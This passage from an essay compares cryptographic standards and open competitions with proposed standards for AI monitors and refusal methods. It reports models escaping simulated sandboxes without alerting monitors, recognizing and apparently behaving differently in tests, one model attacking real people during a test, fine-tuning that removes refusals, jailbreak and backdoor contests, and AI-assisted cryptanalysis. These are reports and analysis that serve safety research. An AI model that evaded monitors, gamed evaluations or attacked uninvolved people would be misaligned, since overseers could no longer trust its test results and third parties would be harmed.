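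The buyer still wouldn't know how the model performs on other traffic. Error rates measured on English chat may not hold for a Brazilian bank whose customers write in Portuguese about fraud. Changing the weights would also void the certificate, even if the change were small. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and co-authors removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals by accident, so a customer who adapts an approved model to medical billing could make it fall short of the standard.

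A monitor's certificate can go out of date even if the monitor stays the same, because the monitor's performance depends on the model it watches. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had models try to get out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. A monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the results, reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts carried out by a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alert. For earlier models the share was below 15%. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, a buyer who relied on the earlier result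 would have badly overestimated the protection.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning also depend on the model. In the same research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best model could do this only for problems that would take the student about six minutes. The more a model can do without writing anything down, the less such a monitor has to read. In the technical report on this research, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

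### A test with a pass mark

A standard could also leave the choice of technique to developers and fix only the test. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is the best-known example. Its first full version, published in December 2024, gives a chatbot thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories, and a group of AI evaluators judges which answers are violations. Grades run from Poor to Excellent, and most are relative to a pair of reference models. A chatbot graded Good, for example, gives roughly as many violating answers as those models do. Only Excellent has a fixed threshold, which is fewer than 0.1% violating answers. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't train on them.

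A buyer learns from such a grade how one version of a chatbot answered one set of prompts, but not how it would hold up against an adaptive attack or after the next update. The grade also depends on the judge. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open-weight models the same 200 harmful prompts with different framings, such as a statement that the situation was real. Across 140 comparisons with the original wording, a simple keyword check found one significant change in how often models complied, while an AI judge found 21. A standard would therefore have to specify the judge as exactly as the prompts.

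Public benchmarks also become less useful over time. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Much of the drop is because the new test is harder, but Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, possibly because those developers had tuned their models to the original. AES's test vectors have been public since 2001 and are still useful, because the ordinary way to pass them is to implement AES correctly.

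### A management process

Most prominent AI standards fix how an organization manages its work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, including policies, risk assessments, assigned responsibilities and internal audits. Companies can pay an outside auditor to certify that they meet these requirements. A buyer learns from the certificate that someone at the company is responsible for AI risks and keeps records of what they do about them, which is useful when something goes wrong. But a company could pass the audit even if a simple jailbreak works on its model.

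The first standard written for the EU AI Act takes the same approach. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management system for organizations that provide AI systems. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates its adoption to July 12, 2026 and its status as a harmonized standard to October 14, 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that regulators presume a product that follows a harmonized standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companion standards are to cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging, among other areas.

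CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains how the two European standards organizations responsible planned to save time. They would let a draft skip the formal vote if it got a positive result in its public enquiry, and would hold comments from the enquiry for the next version. This is tolerable for a document about record-keeping, which a company can amend later, but it would be a strange way to approve a cipher, because a single comment might describe a fatal attack.

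In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary and groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST specifies AES exactly, but it leaves AI developers to choose their own techniques and largely their own thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter commit to assessing severe risks, setting their own criteria for acceptable risk, reporting serious incidents and describing their safeguards to the EU's AI Office. The EU's AI Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the underlying obligations. The code calls for model evaluations but does not prescribe a particular reward model, monitor or method of refusal training.

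Of the five best-known efforts, AILuminate fixes a test and the other four mainly fix a process. A likely reason is that a process can stay the same while the models change every few months. Makers of cryptographic modules also have to manage their work well, but NIST checks their modules too, and those modules implement an exactly specified algorithm. The AI standards have no equivalent of that algorithm.

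### Models that recognize tests

Companies sometimes build products that cheat on tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted to installing software in its diesel cars that recognized emissions tests and cut pollution during them. AI models can cheat without anyone planning it, because a capable model, unlike a cipher, can often tell from an odd or contrived scenario that it is probably being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of US models within months.

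*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) identifies the assumption at risk. Compliance in a test is evidence about deployment only if the model follows much the same policy in both, and when it doesn't, the evidence becomes ambiguous. A simple calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate a when it suspects a test and at rate b when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share t of test runs and a share d of real uses, then

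misbehavior in deployment − misbehavior in the test = (t − d)(b − a)

AISI's figure is a rough estimate of t for one model. In an invented case where t is 0.96, d is 0.10, a is 1% and b is 20%, the test would show misbehavior in about 1.8% of runs, while the true rate in deployment would be about 18%. Larger samples don't help much. A thousand clean runs would normally let a certifier say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the same calculation would give a limit of about 7%, assuming those 40 runs were typical of real use.

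The 96% doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently because of its suspicions. The gap is zero if a equals b, however often a model suspects a test, or if the model is just as suspicious in ordinary use. A certifier would need evidence on all four quantities, and the evidence so far is mixed.

Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they suspect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when one added line identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls them very tentative. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative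 Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment on an Anthropic model that had almost never misbehaved in evaluations. Suppressing the internal activity associated with recognizing tests made the model misbehave more.

Anthropic has also looked for the effect inside Mythos 5.2. An automated investigation linked an internal representation of being in a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the published results give little indication of whether the awareness made those choices better or worse. Without knowing this, readers can't correct the test results for the model's awareness.

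OpenAI's evidence points the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks, in evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. A correct description of the evaluation's purpose raised its success rate substantially, and an incorrect one lowered it. A model that guesses wrongly what the testers want may therefore fail a test of behavior it gets right in ordinary work. Nayan and colleagues also had mixed results. Across 35 models, compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader, and to 12.2% when it said the situation was real.

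So a certifier can't assume that test results are always too flattering, or adjust them all by the same amount. Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes everything as a simulation. A failed test can therefore be reason enough to refuse a certificate, but granting one after a pass requires evidence from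 outside the test.

Car regulators responded to a similar problem by measuring emissions on the road. OpenAI appears to be moving the same way. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, simulations of deployment and adversarial audits. Evidence from real use would make a certificate more believable, but it arrives only after release and covers only the ways people have used the model so far. Testers can also try to remove the clues that a prompt is a test. When Nayan and colleagues controlled for the format of the prompts, several models that had seemed good at spotting evaluations did no better than chance, so they had mostly been recognizing the format. But even when rewriting the prompts reduced the models to chance, simple classifiers applied to their internal activity could still separate test prompts from ordinary ones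 almost perfectly.

Small classifiers present the least difficulty. In the same study, models with 2 billion parameters or fewer were close to chance at telling test conversations from real ones, and a classifier that only scores prompts has little opportunity to behave differently if it detects a test. The assumption that a standardized monitor stays the same is therefore nearly true for a small open-weight model with fixed weights. It is much less true for the monitors that developers increasingly use on their most capable agents. AISI notes that these are typically other frontier models, which may recognize a test as easily as the agents they monitor.

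## Choosing techniques by open competition

A standards body that wanted to approve a small monitor with fixed weights would have to pick one from many candidates. NIST has chosen its best-known algorithms by open competition. The proposal's third premise is that such a competition tends to pick a sound design.

### How a competition runs

The organizer starts by publishing draft requirements for comment. For AES, NIST did this in January 1997, held a public workshop on the criteria in April and issued the formal call in September. According to *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2000), each entry had to be a cipher that worked on 128-bit blocks, accepted keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and would be royalty-free worldwide. Security was the most important criterion, followed by what NIST called cost, which included speed and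 memory, and by qualities such as simplicity.

Entrants submit a complete specification, working code and a claim about the algorithm's strength. In NIST's search for quantum-resistant algorithms, the claim was a category from 1 to 5. Project Eleven's *NIST PQC Security Categories* explains that attacking a category 1 algorithm must be at least as hard as searching for an AES-128 key. Comparing with a familiar algorithm avoids arguments about exact bit counts, which are uncertain for quantum attacks. CAESAR, a competition for ciphers that both encrypt data and detect tampering, also required designers to explain how someone could have hidden a weakness in their cipher and to declare that they had not hidden one.

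The organizer then posts all the entries and invites attacks. Rival entrants have a strong motive to attack, since every cipher they break removes a competitor. After a year or so, the organizer drops the broken and less promising entries, lets the remaining teams make small changes, and starts another round. During the final round for AES, NIST received 136 sets of public comments and 37 conference papers.

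At the end, the organizer picks a winner and publishes the reasons. NIST considered giving each AES finalist a numerical score, but Nechvatal and colleagues say the team rejected this because many criteria were subjective and nobody agreed on the weights. NIST staff therefore used their judgment to choose the winner, and outsiders could check that judgment against a public record.

| Competition | Entries | Candidates left after each stage | Call to selection |
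|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 15 accepted | 5, then 1 (Rijndael) | 1997–2000 |
| SHA-3 | 64 submitted, 51 accepted | 14, 5, then 1 (Keccak) | 2007–2012 |
| Post-quantum algorithms | 82 submitted, 69 accepted | 26, 15, then 4 selected and 4 kept for further study, of which NIST selected 1 | 2016–2025 |
| Additional post-quantum signatures | 50 submitted, 40 accepted | 14, then 9 | Still running |

Rijndael became the AES standard in November 2001. According to NIST's *AES Development*, its validation program had approved more than 5,700 implementations by 2020.

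NIST opened the SHA-3 competition after an attack on SHA-1, the hash function then in wide use. *Third-Round Report of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm Competition* (Chang, Perlner et al., 2012) reports that no attack threatened any of the five finalists in practice. To separate them, NIST looked at how many rounds of each function cryptanalysts had defeated. BLAKE and Keccak had very large security margins, while Grøstl and JH had the smallest. NIST chose Keccak even though cryptanalysts had studied it in somewhat less depth than BLAKE, Grøstl or Skein. One reason was that Keccak's design is very different from that of the existing SHA-2 family, so a single new attack is less likely to defeat both.

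NIST meant its post-quantum process to produce several winners, and its *Fourth Round Status Report* (2025) calls the process only "competition-like". In July 2022 NIST selected the encryption scheme Kyber and the signature schemes Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+. It kept four more encryption schemes for a fourth round and chose one of them, HQC, to avoid depending on a single kind of mathematics. The separate call for more signature schemes had the same purpose. Nine schemes reached that call's third round in May 2026 (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2026). One of them, HAWK, lost some of its claimed strength to a new attack two months later.

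### DES and Dual EC

The first cryptographic competition produced a cipher that was too weak. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, asked for encryption algorithms and ended up with one serious candidate, IBM's DES. *Cryptographic competitions*, by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein (2024), quotes an internal National Security Agency (NSA) history on whether a public standard could resist most attackers but be "weak enough to still permit an attack of some nature". IBM planned a 64-bit key, the NSA wanted 48 bits, and they settled on 56.

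A 56-bit DES key has about 72 quadrillion possible values. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie proposed a version with a longer key, but chip makers objected that it might delay production by a year or two. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The NSA had wanted a short key, but it had also helped strengthen DES against more sophisticated attacks, so the cipher was good in nearly every other respect. The open call gave little protection because there was only one real candidate and the NSA was working with both the entrant and the judge.

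NIST standardized Dual EC DRBG, a generator of random numbers for making keys, without a competition in 2006. The generator keeps a secret number, s, and uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. From sP it computes the next secret number, and from sQ it computes the output. Suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. Multiplying the point behind one output by d gives

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

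and therefore the next secret number, from which all later outputs follow. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but that costs an attacker at most 65,536 guesses.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed this out in 2007. The NSA had supplied P and Q, and nobody outside the agency could tell whether it also knew d. NIST did not advise against using the generator until September 2013, after press reports based on Edward Snowden's documents suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness. NIST removed the generator from a draft of the revised standard in April 2014 and finalized the revision in 2015. In 2014 NIST's outside advisers blamed shortcomings in its procedures and urged it to use open competitions where appropriate. A competition would very likely have eliminated Dual EC, because it was suspicious and roughly a thousand times slower than the alternatives.

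### Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow, a signature scheme, was a finalist in the third round of the post-quantum process. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed how to recover the secret key for its smallest parameters in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. NIST announced its selections five months later.

SIKE was one of the four encryption schemes that NIST kept for its fourth round in July 2022. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered the key of its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *SIKE Broken* (2022). Later versions of the attack took 11 seconds for much larger parameters. The attack combined extra information that the two parties exchange as part of the method with a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani published in 1997. The method behind SIKE dated from 2011, so the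 mathematics needed to break it was available from the start. In 2021, Microsoft had offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a toy version.

NIST's staff saw the episode as a success. In Inside Quantum Technology's *Moody*, Dustin Moody, who leads the post-quantum project, says this is how NIST expects the process to work. NIST had held SIKE back because it came from a newer area of research, though Moody admits that after three rounds NIST was starting to gain some confidence in it. In FedScoop's *NIST post-quantum algorithm candidate’s future uncertain, with second attack proposed*, Lily Chen, who manages NIST's cryptography group, calls the attack a sign that researchers take the process seriously. She adds that NIST accepts only minor changes to a broken candidate, which stops a team from entering what is really a new and unexamined design.

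The cryptographer Jonathan Katz was less reassured. In The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC*, he observed that SIKE was the second scheme in six months to be completely broken after reaching the third round. He also noted that three of the four newly selected algorithms rest on fairly new assumptions. Moody and Chen are right that public attack caught both SIKE and Rainbow before they became standards, but the process didn't guarantee this. If Beullens had started work on Rainbow a year later, NIST might well have standardized it.

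### Bernstein's case against competitions

Bernstein organized CAESAR, has entered several NIST competitions and co-designed SPHINCS+. He says he can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without competitions, but he complains that cryptographers assume competitions are safe without measuring how often they fail.

In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) counted how many of the 69 entries that NIST accepted in 2017 had known breaks by November 2023. An entry counted as broken if its smallest version was easier to attack than AES-128.

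- Of all 69 entries, 33 were broken, or 48%.
- Of the 48 that survived the first round of attacks, 12 were broken later, or 25%.
- NIST's second-round candidates drew on 28 of those 48, and 10 of the 28 were broken later, or 36%.

So only two of the 20 survivors NIST passed over (10%) were broken later. If the 12 later breaks had been spread at random among the 48 survivors, those 20 would have had two or fewer about 4% of the time. This doesn't prove NIST judged poorly, because cryptanalysts spend their time on algorithms that may become standards, and the 20 rejected entries may have weaknesses nobody has looked for. Nobody has broken the schemes NIST finally selected, either. Still, about one in three entries that survived one round of attack and won the endorsement of NIST's experts were broken within five years.

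In *Cryptographic competitions*, Bernstein gives several reasons why a long contest can still pick a weak winner. One is that speed is easy to measure and tends to decide between entries that nobody has broken. In the AES competition, NIST judged that Serpent had a high security margin and Rijndael, the winner, an adequate one. Its only complaints about Serpent concerned performance. Eli Biham, one of Serpent's designers, had put the minimum safe number of rounds at 17 for Serpent, which had 32, and at 8 for Rijndael, which had 10. Serpent's loss gives later designers a reason to cut their security margins. Some people asked NIST to add rounds to Rijndael, but it declined, partly because much of the performance testing would have had to start again.

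Another reason is that there are few good cryptanalysts. A competition attracts them, but it also creates dozens of new algorithms for them to study. NIST stopped taking comments on the AES finalists nine months after naming them. A group of European reviewers thought the effort spent on those finalists was very limited compared with the 17 person-years IBM had spent on DES. Bernstein also thinks that researchers have little incentive to settle on secure algorithms, because a steady supply of broken ones gives them papers to write.

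A simple formula from the same paper shows the remaining risk. Let p be the probability that the public breaks an algorithm during a three-year competition, and q the probability that someone breaks it eventually. A winner drawn at random from the survivors is breakable with probability

(q − p)/(1 − p)

In Bernstein's example, 100 of 1,000 proposals are broken within three years and another 10 in the following 12 years. The winner, chosen from the 900 that survived the first three years, is then breakable with a probability of at least 10/900, or about 1.1%. Cryptographers who worry about events with a probability of 2^-64 accept this much larger risk without calculating it.

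Attacks on the winners also keep improving. Bernstein's cr.yp.to post *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) cites papers from October 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that each claim to reduce the security of schemes like Kyber by a few bits. Bernstein recommends using such schemes together with older elliptic-curve encryption, so that an attacker has to break both. NIST decided against naming a backup for AES because vendors feared customers would demand both algorithms, but it selected HQC as an alternative to Kyber.

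Defenders of competitions can accept nearly all of this. AES has lasted a quarter of a century, and Bernstein wrote in 2024 that nothing had publicly gone wrong with CAESAR's winners in the 59 months since they were selected. The figures suggest that competitions work mostly by eliminating bad entries, which takes years of skilled attack. An alignment competition would need comparable effort, and its organizers should expect at least half the entries to fail.

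### Contests in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have held public contests for years, but most have ranked only attackers. In 2017 Aleksander Madry's group at MIT published two image classifiers trained to resist small changes to their inputs, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). Anyone could submit altered versions of the 10,000 test images, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale for MNIST, or by more than 8 on a 0-to-255 scale for CIFAR-10. A leaderboard ranked the attacks by how far they lowered the classifier's accuracy. The group kept the weights secret at first and released them later that year.

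The best attacks brought accuracy down to about 88% on MNIST and 44% on CIFAR-10. This was only a point or two lower than under the group's own attacks, so its estimate of the classifiers' strength held up well. No other machine-learning contest has come as close to the success of cryptographic competitions. But other researchers soon fooled the MNIST classifier with changes the rules did not allow, and each contest tested only one defense, so neither could be used to choose among defenses.

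In 2018, researchers at Google and elsewhere announced the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples challenge, which invited both defenses and attacks. Defenders were to submit a classifier that could tell birds from bicycles and could decline to answer when unsure. Attackers could submit any image, as long as human judges agreed on what it showed, and one confident mistake would break the defense. A defense that survived for 90 days would win a prize. Several entries did well in a warm-up against a fixed set of attacks, but the main contest appears never to have opened.

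In a contest at the 2024 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), teams hid a short secret in a language model's instructions and defended it with extra instructions and filters. The organizers rejected defenses that made the model much less useful, and accepted more than 40. Teams then attacked one another's defenses in about 137,000 conversations. Every defense failed at least once, so a competition that standardized only unbroken entries would have had no winner.

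The second SaTML contest was about detecting sabotage. The organizers had planted backdoors in five language models, so that adding a secret string to any request made the model comply with it. Entrants had to find strings that worked as well as the planted ones. The best entries came close, but none did better. The contest ranked search methods that a defender could use, and the organizers had the advantage of knowing the right answers.

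The company Gray Swan AI, working with AISI and others, ran a much larger contest in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 scenarios, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3%. When the organizers later replayed some of the strongest attacks, nearly every agent broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. AI companies supplied the agents and the contest ranked the attackers, so it could compare whole agents but not the techniques inside them.

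Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests of a pair of monitors, one for the user's messages and one for the model's answers. In the first test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to jailbreak a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

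Anthropic then improved the system and opened it to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it in total, or roughly two person-years. No one got past the monitors on all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. It judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case.

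This test had several features of a good cryptographic contest, including a stated goal, cash prizes, a published result and a fixed target, since Anthropic left the monitors unchanged throughout. But Anthropic was the entrant, the organizer and the final judge, and no rival defense took part. An automatic grader decided whether each answer was detailed enough, and a rerun would have changed 0.26% of its verdicts. The result is good evidence that a universal jailbreak existed and took some effort to find, but a buyer can't use it to determine whether another company's monitor would have lasted longer.

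### A competition among monitors

Nobody has run a competition to select a standard monitor, but existing contests suggest what one might look like. It should start with monitors for AI agents, where a program can check whether an attack has succeeded. The organizers could place the agents in simulated offices and forbid a short list of actions, such as sending a marked file to an outside address. An attacker would win by getting an agent to take a forbidden action before the monitor blocked it.

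Entrants would submit the monitor's weights and code, a fixed threshold, a description of the training data and a numerical claim about the monitor's strength. Typically, they might claim that an attacker who knows everything about the monitor succeeds in fewer than one attempt in 10,000, or about 13 bits of security. They would also have to explain how someone could have planted a backdoor in the monitor, as CAESAR's entrants did for their ciphers. A limit on running costs would keep out monitors too expensive to use. A reasonable limit would be 25% of the cost of running the model, since the improved version of Anthropic's monitors added 23.7%.

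The limit on false alarms could be one in 1,000 ordinary tasks. Testing this takes a large sample. In Anthropic's sample of 5,000 conversations, a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals was too small to distinguish from chance. A sample of 100,000 tasks would be precise enough, because a monitor exactly at the limit would raise about 100 false alarms, give or take 10. The organizers should keep these tasks secret and draw them from several companies and languages.

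Each monitor would have to guard five agents built on different base models. The organizers would announce three open-weight models at the start, so that attackers could practice on their own computers. For the last round, they would add two more from the newest available, and entrants could not adjust their monitors for these. A monitor that did well on the first three and badly on the last two should not receive a certificate covering future models.

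In the final round, 50 teams might each get 1,000 attempts against each of five monitors, plus a fixed amount of computing power to prepare attacks, including attacks by AI models. That makes 250,000 attempts, slightly fewer than the chats in Anthropic's public test. A monitor whose failure rate was exactly the claimed one in 10,000 would fail about five times in its 50,000 attempts. If a monitor never failed, and if attempts were independent, the organizers could say with 95% confidence that its failure rate was below about one in 17,000, or 14 bits. A contest of this size can't support a much stronger claim. Prizes should go both to the attackers and to the designers of the monitors that last longest, and every entrant should be free to attack the others.

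The attack phase could last a year, with two months on all entries, four on the best ten and six on the last five. Anthropic's monitors were broken on the sixth day, so many entries would probably fail early. A year is short compared with the 28 months between the AES submissions and the choice of Rijndael, and even a long contest can end too soon. The organizers of eSTREAM, a European competition for stream ciphers, had to remove a broken cipher from their list of winners after five months. But if the competition lasted as long as the one for SHA-3, all the base models would be obsolete before it ended.

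Researchers could probably agree on what entrants should submit and on a rough timetable. They have not agreed on an acceptable rate of false alarms, because a bank and a hobbyist's coding tool can tolerate very different rates, and there is no shared sample of ordinary traffic on which to measure them. They also don't know how many base models a monitor must handle before it can be trusted with a new one. The hardest choice is what resources to assume attackers have. Cryptographers can require that an attack take at least as much computation as searching for an AES-128 key, which is more than anyone can perform. No known monitor comes near that level, and one that stops a bored customer for a year might fail against a government within a day, so the organizers would have to decide which attackers to plan for.

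## Confidence from public attack, and what secrecy does to it

Confidence in AES comes from 25 years of failed attacks. A standardized monitor or refusal method would need a similar record. Whether it could build one depends on how hard people attack it and how much they know about it.

### Why failed attacks count as evidence

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key should need to be secret, for two reasons. First, a design that thousands of people use will eventually leak, and replacing it is slow and expensive, whereas changing a key is easy. Second, outsiders can't properly test a design they can't see. Transit systems around the world, including London's, adopted the MIFARE Classic, a contactless card that went on sale in 1994 with a secret cipher. In 2008, researchers who had reconstructed the cipher from the chip showed that they could recover its keys in seconds. The cipher had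 gone some fourteen years without a serious published attack, mostly because hardly anyone outside the company could examine it. Its key was only 48 bits long, which outside reviewers would have objected to immediately.

A small calculation shows what a failed attack is worth. Suppose a design has probability f of containing a flaw that attackers could find, and that they find such flaws at a steady rate r per unit of effort. If they have spent effort E and found nothing, the probability that the design is flawed is

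f e^(−rE) / (1 − f + f e^(−rE))

This is Bernstein's formula for the winner of a competition, with effort in place of years. If f is 30%, the probability falls to about 2% when rE is 3, but is still 28% when hardly anyone has tried to break the design and rE is 0.1. In either case, the design could have gone unbroken for ten years.

The formula assumes that successful attackers publish their results, and spy agencies generally don't. It also covers only flaws that attackers and their tools can find, and those tools improved a great deal in 2026.

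### Claude's attacks on HAWK and AES

HAWK, the candidate signature scheme that lost some of its claimed strength in July 2026, relies on a disguised lattice, a regular grid of points in more than a thousand dimensions. It applies a secret transformation to a very simple grid and publishes the result. Anyone who can undo the transformation can forge signatures. According to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026), HAWK reached the third round on May 14 after 18 months of evaluation.

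By then two Dutch cryptographers, Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had come close to an attack. They had proved that anyone who found an unusual symmetry in HAWK's grid could halve the size of the problem, but they didn't know whether an attacker could find one. Pulles (2025) presented this work in *Hawk* at NIST's conference. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found the symmetry. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis explain the resulting attack, which uses the public key to compute a second grid with half as many dimensions as HAWK's. One of the shortest vectors in that grid encodes the symmetry, which van Gent and Pulles's method turns into a working key. Earlier attacks on related problems had all used a different symmetry, complex conjugation.

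The attack reduces the number of basic operations needed to recover a HAWK-512 key from 2^150 to at most 2^108, and Straznickas and Weis estimate that about 2^81 would be enough in practice. By the same kind of count, NIST estimates that a search for an AES-128 key takes roughly 2^143 operations, so HAWK-512 dropped from just above its security target to far below it. This is clearly a break in the cryptographic sense, even though nobody can carry out 2^108 operations. To show that the method works, Straznickas and Weis recovered the keys of two examples of HAWK-256, a weakened size that the designers had published as a challenge. Each recovery took a few hours on one server.

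Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. One AI agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, but a second agent pursued it and convinced the first.

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, as The Hacker News (2026) reported, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists it as withdrawn by its team. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, explains in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that larger keys would make HAWK secure again but too inefficient to compete.

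Ducas also says that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* also reports a weaker attack that took a different route. It appeared in a preprint dated July 17, and a forum post attributed it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. So HAWK would probably have been broken anyway. Still, the people best placed to find the missing step had been studying the problem for at least a year, and an outsider with a model found it in under three days of computing.

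The second attack was on AES-128 cut from ten rounds to seven. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, started from a 2013 attack in which the attacker guesses nine bytes of the key and checks each guess against a huge precomputed table. Claude devised a way to match table entries that works whatever the value of one of those bytes, so the attacker needs 256 times fewer guesses. Each match takes longer to compute, but after further savings the attack runs 200 to 800 times faster than the 2013 attack.

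That overstates the gain, because the attacker must still get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 chosen blocks, which is now a larger burden than the computation. When Nasr and Carlini rebalanced the attack to reduce its largest requirement, they got it down to about 2^96.3, compared with 2^99 for the 2013 attack. This improvement of 2.7 bits, or a factor of about six, is respectable after 13 years without progress, and the full cipher is still safe.

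Anthropic also reports preliminary results on less famous ciphers. LEA, an international standard for small devices, has 24 rounds. Claude found an attack on 13 of them that takes under an hour on a desktop computer.

| Target | Best earlier attack | Attack found with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 operations | at most 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 operations | at most 2^182 |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 2^99 time, 2^105 chosen blocks | about 2^89 to 2^91 time, 2^105 chosen blocks |
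| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2^86 work, 2^98 pairs of messages | under an hour, fewer than 2^30 messages |

The AES attack was much harder to check than the HAWK attack. Anyone can run the HAWK attack and test the key it produces, but nobody can run the AES attack. Two researchers, neither a cryptographer, therefore spent nearly a month convincing themselves that a week of Claude's work was right. On NIST's public forum, the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen argued that people who publish AI-assisted attacks should always supply either a proof that a computer can check or a working demonstration on a smaller target. Another cryptographer, Daniel Apon, asked for a common standard for judging such claims, because human reviewers will otherwise be overwhelmed.

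### CryptanalysisBench and China's candidates

*CryptanalysisBench* measures the same ability across 191 tasks, using security games like those in cryptographers' definitions. The model must submit its attack as a finished script, which is then tested against fresh keys. If the game is to guess one bit, the script must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which random guessing would do about once in a thousand tries.

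Five models broke between 65% and 86% of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Some of these breaks probably relied on memory. As a control, the researchers included AIMer, a Korean signature scheme whose best attack was published after the models' training data ended. Four of six models broke it in at least one setting, but none used the published paper's main method.

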